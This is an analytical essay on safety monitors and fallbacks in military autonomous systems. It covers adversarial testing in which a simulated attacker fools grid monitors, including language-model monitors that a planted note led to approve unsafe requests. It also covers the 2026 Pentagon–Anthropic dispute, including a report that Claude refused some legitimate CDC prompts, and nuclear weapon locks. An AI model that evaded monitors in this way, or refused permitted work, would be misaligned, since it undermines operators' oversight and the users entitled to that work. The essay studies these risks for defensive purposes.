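Designers can set a limit on interruptions before a system enters service, as the Air Force did with its nuisance budget. Better prediction helps them stay within it. In the mission-level driving study, a monitor that predicted one step ahead switched to the fallback 16.8 times per run, and the car completed 52 per cent of its missions. Predicting four steps ahead cut the switches to 5.2 per run and raised completion to 72 per cent, because the monitor could act while there was still time to recover and so did not have to keep intervening.

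Designers can also limit how many precautionary stops each monitor can trigger during a mission. If each stop lasts five minutes and the limit is three an hour, an enemy who keeps tripping the same monitor can take up at most a quarter of the drone's time. But an enemy who knows the limit can use up the three stops and then create a real danger when that monitor can no longer stop the drone.

The safer design changes the drone's response when it reaches its quota of stops. After the third stop, the drone might switch to another sensor, lock its weapon and request an operator's review. Hard limits, such as the edge of the permitted area, should have no quota. However, enough drones requesting review at once could overload the operators.

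### Testing against an opponent who adapts

To find out how a control handles an enemy and not just random faults, testers need opponents who know the design and can change their approach after each failure.

Xia let the simulated attacker design a separate attack for each monitor and gave it all of the monitor's settings, but not the readings the monitor would receive. Xia developed the attacks on old cases, then tested the method unchanged on 300 new ones. The attacker had found a route that the earlier tests missed. It made solar plants report that they were already near full output, so the monitor calculated that a request would barely raise the voltage. Xia closed this route by having the monitor calculate the rise from the operator's own commands, and then let the attacker adapt again.

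| How the monitor used the four independent meters | Unsafe requests approved before the repair | After the repair, with a newly adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the limit directly, then tried part of the request | 87% | 20% |
| Blended the readings into its estimate | 98% | 78% |
| Blended them, but gave suspect data less weight | 98% | 36% |

The direct check was still the best after the repair, but its figure was 20 per cent, far above the 3 per cent in the first tests. A defence contractor who reported only the 3 per cent would be accurate but badly misleading. Even the 20 per cent covers only the kinds of attack that Xia's simulated enemy could choose from.

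Xia's attacker only tried to get dangerous requests approved, so the study doesn't show how easily an enemy could force stops by making the monitor reject safe ones. But one result suggests this is a danger. When the grid's records misstated which switches were open, a monitor with standard error tests had a perfect safety score because it approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one until someone corrected the records.

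A test of a control should measure how often it stops sound missions and how often it misses real hazards, both under attack and without one. Suppose an enemy can make control A stop 30 per cent of sound missions, and A misses 2 per cent of real hazards, while the rates for control B are 8 and 5 per cent. One mission in 100 contains a real hazard. If a missed hazard is as bad as 20 lost missions, A's errors are equivalent to losing about 30 missions in every 100, and B's to losing about 9. If a missed hazard means a strike on civilians, and the force treats it as equal to 1,000 lost missions, the totals are about 50 for A and 58 for B. Which control is better depends on how missed hazards are weighed against lost missions, so testers need to publish both rates and leave the weighting to whoever is responsible for the mission.

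They also need to estimate the enemy's costs. If a trick costs F to develop and c to attempt, and each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the enemy's average cost per forced stop is

F/(np) + c/p

Suppose a trick costs $100,000 to develop and $500 to attempt, and succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 attempts. Each forced stop costs the enemy $750 on average. If better evidence cuts the success rate to 10 per cent, and a software update ends the trick after 100 attempts, the cost rises to $15,000 per stop.

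The design of the fallback matters as much. If an enemy spends $750 to trigger a stop that halts the defender's work for two hours, it pays $375 per hour of lost work. If it has to spend $15,000 and the stop lasts three minutes, it pays $300,000 per hour. Real costs are uncertain, and an enemy may pay a great deal to protect one convoy on one night, but testers can use this calculation to see which improvement would raise the price most.

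DARPA's SABER programme, which attacks autonomous vehicles in realistic exercises, could measure these rates and the resources attackers need. Its teams would have to record every needless halt and early return as well as every wrong identification, and how much time, equipment and inside knowledge it took to cause each one.

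## Do safety controls cost a force more than they save?

The defences that make it harder for an enemy to force a system to stop also burden the force that installs them, which must spend months on testing and end some missions early. How much of this burden to accept became a political dispute in the United States in 2026.

### The case for speed

The main official argument for accepting more risk is in a strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) describes military AI as a race and declares that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend. The strategy calls for troops to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also sets up a board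 that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it lists testing and certification among the areas where obstacles should be removed.

The strategy does not estimate either risk, but the war in Ukraine supports its concern about delay. Excalibur shells lost most of their accuracy there within months, so a year-long review may approve a weapon the enemy has already learned to defeat. Fast updates also reduce how long an enemy's tricks keep working.

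Suppose a new program makes each mission 20 per cent more valuable and a force flies 1,000 missions a month. Delaying the program three months for extra testing then loses the equivalent of 600 missions. If the testing lowers the chance of serious harm from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent per mission, and the program serves for two years, the testing prevents 48 incidents. It is worthwhile if each incident is worse than losing 12.5 missions. If a newer model replaces the program after six months, the same testing prevents only 12 incidents, and each must be worse than losing 50 missions to justify it. Rapid replacement strengthens the Pentagon's case, unless most of the testing carries over from one version to the next.

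This argument is about delay before a system enters service. It does not show that a weapon already in service would do better without its area limits or abort command, and the strategy does not propose removing them.

### The case that reliable AI is safer AI

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, calls the choice between safety and performance a "false dichotomy". In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, the former official argues that an accurate, reliable model is both the safest for its users and the most effective in combat. The article describes a film in which a submarine captain turns off the safety features on his torpedoes, and one comes back and sinks his own ship. It recommends that the Pentagon approve each model for a specific use after statistical tests, instead of declaring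 it safe for government work in general.

Better equipment can reduce both false alarms and missed faults. The navigation monitor described earlier compared two position estimates whose gap normally varied by about 10 metres, and no threshold made both errors rare. If better sensors halve the variation to 5 metres, an alarm set at 15 metres goes off falsely on about 0.1 per cent of normal readings and misses about 0.1 per cent of typical faults.

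However, an enemy who can create a 60-metre gap will still set off the alarm, and someone still has to set the threshold, however good the sensors are. Better sensors make the trade-off less severe, but they do not protect a drone from a jammer that has really cut its link.

### The case that weak safeguards help the enemy

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that lower safety standards could put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They point out that safety engineers have long required critical systems to be reliable and available. A weapon that an enemy can stop at will would fail this standard, as would one that attacks the wrong target.

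On security, Khlaaf and West argue that general-purpose models give an enemy more ways in. Commercial and military versions share training data, components and suppliers, so an attacker may be able to corrupt a military system without reaching a military network. They also object that AI companies have replaced measurable safety targets with general tests of what a model can do. Industrial safety standards set numerical limits on failure. At the lowest of four levels, a safety function may fail on 1 to 10 per cent of the occasions when it is needed, and at the highest on no more than 0.01 per cent.

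The paper argues from engineering standards and earlier security research, and does not measure attacks on military AI in service. Xia's experiment supports part of the argument, because after reading a planted note, language models approved unsafe requests until an outside checker blocked them. Neither work tests the larger claim that such weaknesses would outweigh the benefits of faster adoption.

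In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09 could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in countries that host American forces (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). The United States could then lose its bases or overflight rights there, which he suggested gives an adversary a reason to cause such an incident deliberately. He cited no example, and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the threat.

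### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead, and the January strategy made similar wording standard for AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

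On 27 February 2026, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a memo in which Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or alter its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Michael described the model as a black box that might contain back doors. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. In a later statement, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to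 call them in real time for an exception to the company's limits on Claude's use. If so, a commander might have to wait for a company's answer during a battle.

The Pentagon can make its case without showing that a vendor wants to sabotage anything. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty simply by reserving control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on.

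Anthropic replied in a court filing that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the Pentagon could test them first, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. In the California case, the government did not rebut evidence that a deployed model stays the same until a new version replaces it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The company had also told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

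Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation made under a law about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim of back-door access. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, and Lin saw no basis for believing that the company would. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

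On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the opinion by the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the law behind that designation covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive was needed. On the missing switch, it noted that Anthropic shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones indefinitely. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

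Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

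On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in place in the meantime.

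The rulings establish less about forced stops than the quotations suggest. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to halt the operation its executive had asked about. Neither court found that a supplier had ever stopped a model in use, and the Washington court held only that the Pentagon could reasonably act on the risk.

### A supplier's control and an enemy's

A supplier and an enemy could both stop the same model, but they would do it in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

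| | Supplier | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Possible route | Changes a new version before delivery, or withdraws a service that it hosts | Plants text or signals that set off the model's caution, or breaks into a network |
| What it needs | A role in training, delivering or running the model | Influence over the model's inputs, or stolen access |
| What limits the danger | Tests of each version, a copy on the force's own computers, a second supplier | Isolated inputs, independent evidence, fallbacks that keep part of the mission going |

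An enemy cannot trigger a contract term. Deleting Anthropic's two limits would have settled who decides how the military uses Claude, but it would not have made it harder for an enemy to stall the model with a planted document. A company can also accept "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The refusals were unplanned and happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not because of a contract clause. Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem.

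An enemy who breaks into a supplier and can alter the next version of a model has the power that Michael feared Anthropic would use. Testing each version before it enters service guards against tampering by either the supplier or an intruder, but the January strategy would leave at most 30 days for it. A force that keeps the last approved version ready as a fallback can test for longer and still have a model to use.

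### Always and never

Nuclear weapons posed an extreme form of the same problem. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want the weapons to always work when they give the order and never go off without it. A lock that prevents unauthorised use can also block an authorised launch if the code is lost or the lock fails.

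Accidents showed why "never" needed more attention. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

In 1962, President Kennedy ordered code locks, known as *permissive action links*, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Many officers disliked the idea. In a war, the Soviet Union might have been able to cause a forced stop by destroying headquarters or cutting communications before the codes reached the crews. The Navy held out longest. Its missile submarines, which are hard to contact under water, had no comparable lock requiring an outside code until 1997.

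The best-known story about this resistance is disputed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. By Blair's account, crews had a checklist that required them to confirm the panel showed only zeros, and the practice lasted until 1977. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014 that the Air Force had denied this, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

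Blair saw the checklist himself, but the public case rests largely on his testimony. The official denial is short, and the Air Force released no records that would settle the matter. The denial's wording might also be consistent with the panel showing zeros while another code, or none, was in effect. Even if Blair was right, a lone officer could not have launched a missile by dialling zeros, because a launch also required two officers to turn their keys together. The story is weak evidence about the code itself, but the military's wider reluctance to accept the locks is much better documented.

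A safety device can also cause the failure that officers feared, a weapon that does not work when needed. Historians of the Polaris submarine missile have reported that one early type of warhead contained a wire that prevented an accidental nuclear explosion and had to be pulled out during arming. The wire became brittle and could break, which would have made the warhead a dud. By some estimates, this affected more than half of the warheads at one point in the 1960s. Nobody noticed at first because the weapons were not in use.

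Later warheads reduced the conflict by making each safety device respond to a more specific condition. A *strong link* blocks the arming signal until it receives a distinctive pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A *weak link* fails early in a fire, so the warhead can no longer detonate. Neither needs a message from headquarters, which an enemy could block. Drone designers can copy this principle, but a drone meets confusing conditions on every flight, while a nuclear warhead spends almost all its life in storage.

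### A break-even calculation

A control pays for itself if the harm it prevents per mission exceeds the missions it loses. If p is the chance of serious harm without the control, e the share of that harm the control stops, and H the harm measured in lost missions, the control is worthwhile while the share of missions it wrongly stops, s, satisfies

s < p × e × H

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real weapon. Suppose each mission has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and the control prevents 80 per cent of those cases. If the harm is as bad as losing 10 missions, the control can wrongly stop up to 4 per cent of missions and still be worth having. That limit rises to 40 per cent if the harm is as bad as losing 100 missions.

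| System | Assumed harm, in lost missions | Wrongly stopped missions that the control can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor, no friendly or civilian aircraft nearby | 2 | 0.8% |
| Scout drone | 10 | 4% |
| Missile interceptor near an airliner route | 20 | 8% |
| Strike near civilians | 100 | 40% |
| Nuclear warning | No defensible figure | The formula gives no useful answer |

For a scout drone, serious harm might mean a collision with a friendly helicopter. A control would then break even if it sent home one in 25 sound missions, or if it interrupted nearly every two-hour search for five minutes, which is about 4 per cent of the search.

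Missile interceptors can tolerate far fewer forced stops, because each one may let a missile through to its target. But they still need controls. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Stricter controls are easier to justify near an airliner route, where one mistake could kill hundreds of people. A commander could require approval for shots toward the route and let the system fire faster elsewhere.

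Preventing a strike near civilians justifies many stops, but even 40 per cent may not be enough under heavy jamming. In the earlier example, jamming cut 60 of 100 links. With the figures used here, a rule that sent all 60 drones home would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least as bad as losing 150 missions.

If the harm is worse than losing 200 missions, flying without the control does more harm than good on average. The alternative to using the control is then not to fly, so frequent forced stops don't justify flying without it. If the harm is worse than losing 1,000 missions, flying isn't worthwhile even with the control, because it still lets through harm on one mission in 1,000. The force would then need a better control or a different plan. A control that misses 20 per cent of dangers would not reach even the lowest level of the industrial standard that Khlaaf and West cite.

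The formula does not work for nuclear warning, because the chance that a false warning leads to a launch is tiny and unknown, and the harm has no agreed value. Multiplying the two can produce almost any answer. A system that stops reporting when it is unsure could also fail to report a real attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no attack and stood the crews down. The safest arrangement is to keep issuing warnings but not let any warning trigger a launch by itself.

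Engineers can measure p, e and s at least roughly, but H is a judgement about how many lost missions a dead civilian or a downed airliner is worth. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and society's decision-makers should decide which are acceptable. Much of the disagreement between the Pentagon and its critics may come from different values of H, which neither side has published.

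### What the sum leaves out

The formula treats the chance of harm as fixed, but removing a control may raise it. If a drone no longer checks its position, an enemy has more reason to send it a false one. Suppose the chance of serious harm then rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent, and the control would have prevented only 40 per cent of that harm because attacks are harder to catch than accidents. If serious harm is as bad as losing 10 missions, the control is worth keeping even if it forces stops on up to 12 per cent of missions, three times the original figure. A force that compares today's accident rate with today's forced stops will therefore underestimate the control's value.

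The enemy can also learn to cause more stops. A control that stops 1 per cent of sound missions in tests might stop 10 per cent after a month of war. At 10 per cent, the control would do more harm than good for the scout drone in the table. But it would still catch some dangers, so the force should try a shorter fallback or better evidence before removing it. Commanders need the current rate to make this choice, and they can't get it from peacetime trials.

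The formula also treats all missions as equally valuable, but an enemy can save its tricks for the most important ones. If the stopped missions are worth five times the average, the scout drone's limit falls from 4 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Averages hide this problem, because a control that works on 99 days out of 100 may still fail on the day the enemy crosses the river.

Other factors left out of the comparison favour the control. When a mission stops early, the drone usually returns with its weapon, and both can be used again. Soldiers and allied governments may refuse to work alongside a weapon that has killed the wrong people, and the force would then lose far more than one mission.

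### Effects on escalation

A forced stop often gives governments more time to decide how to respond than a wrongful attack does. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If the drone had merely turned back, he would have had even less reason to retaliate. If an enemy tricked an armed American drone into hitting an ally's troops, the kind of incident Gallego's letter warns of, both governments could face demands for a response before anyone had examined the logs.

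Safety controls can also hasten an attack if a commander expects them to fail. Suppose drones need a working link to attack and the enemy is likely to start jamming within the hour. The commander may order the attack now, or switch the drones to a mode that needs no approval, before diplomats have finished talking. A fallback that keeps the drones useful for reconnaissance under jamming reduces this pressure, because the commander can wait without losing all use of them.

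Speed adds to the danger. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, describes a war game set in the Pacific in which the quick reactions of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game is not enough to estimate how often this would happen in a real crisis, but it suggests that a pause for human approval can be worth more in a tense peace than in open war, when both sides are already shooting.

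A defender can also mistake an attack on monitors for a more serious attack. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) warns that some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy might jam such a satellite only to send drones home, but the defender could see the loss of nuclear warning as preparation for a nuclear strike. Putting drone control and nuclear warning on separate systems would cost money and would not stop enemies from forcing drones to return, but it would help the defender recognise when an attack was aimed only at drones.
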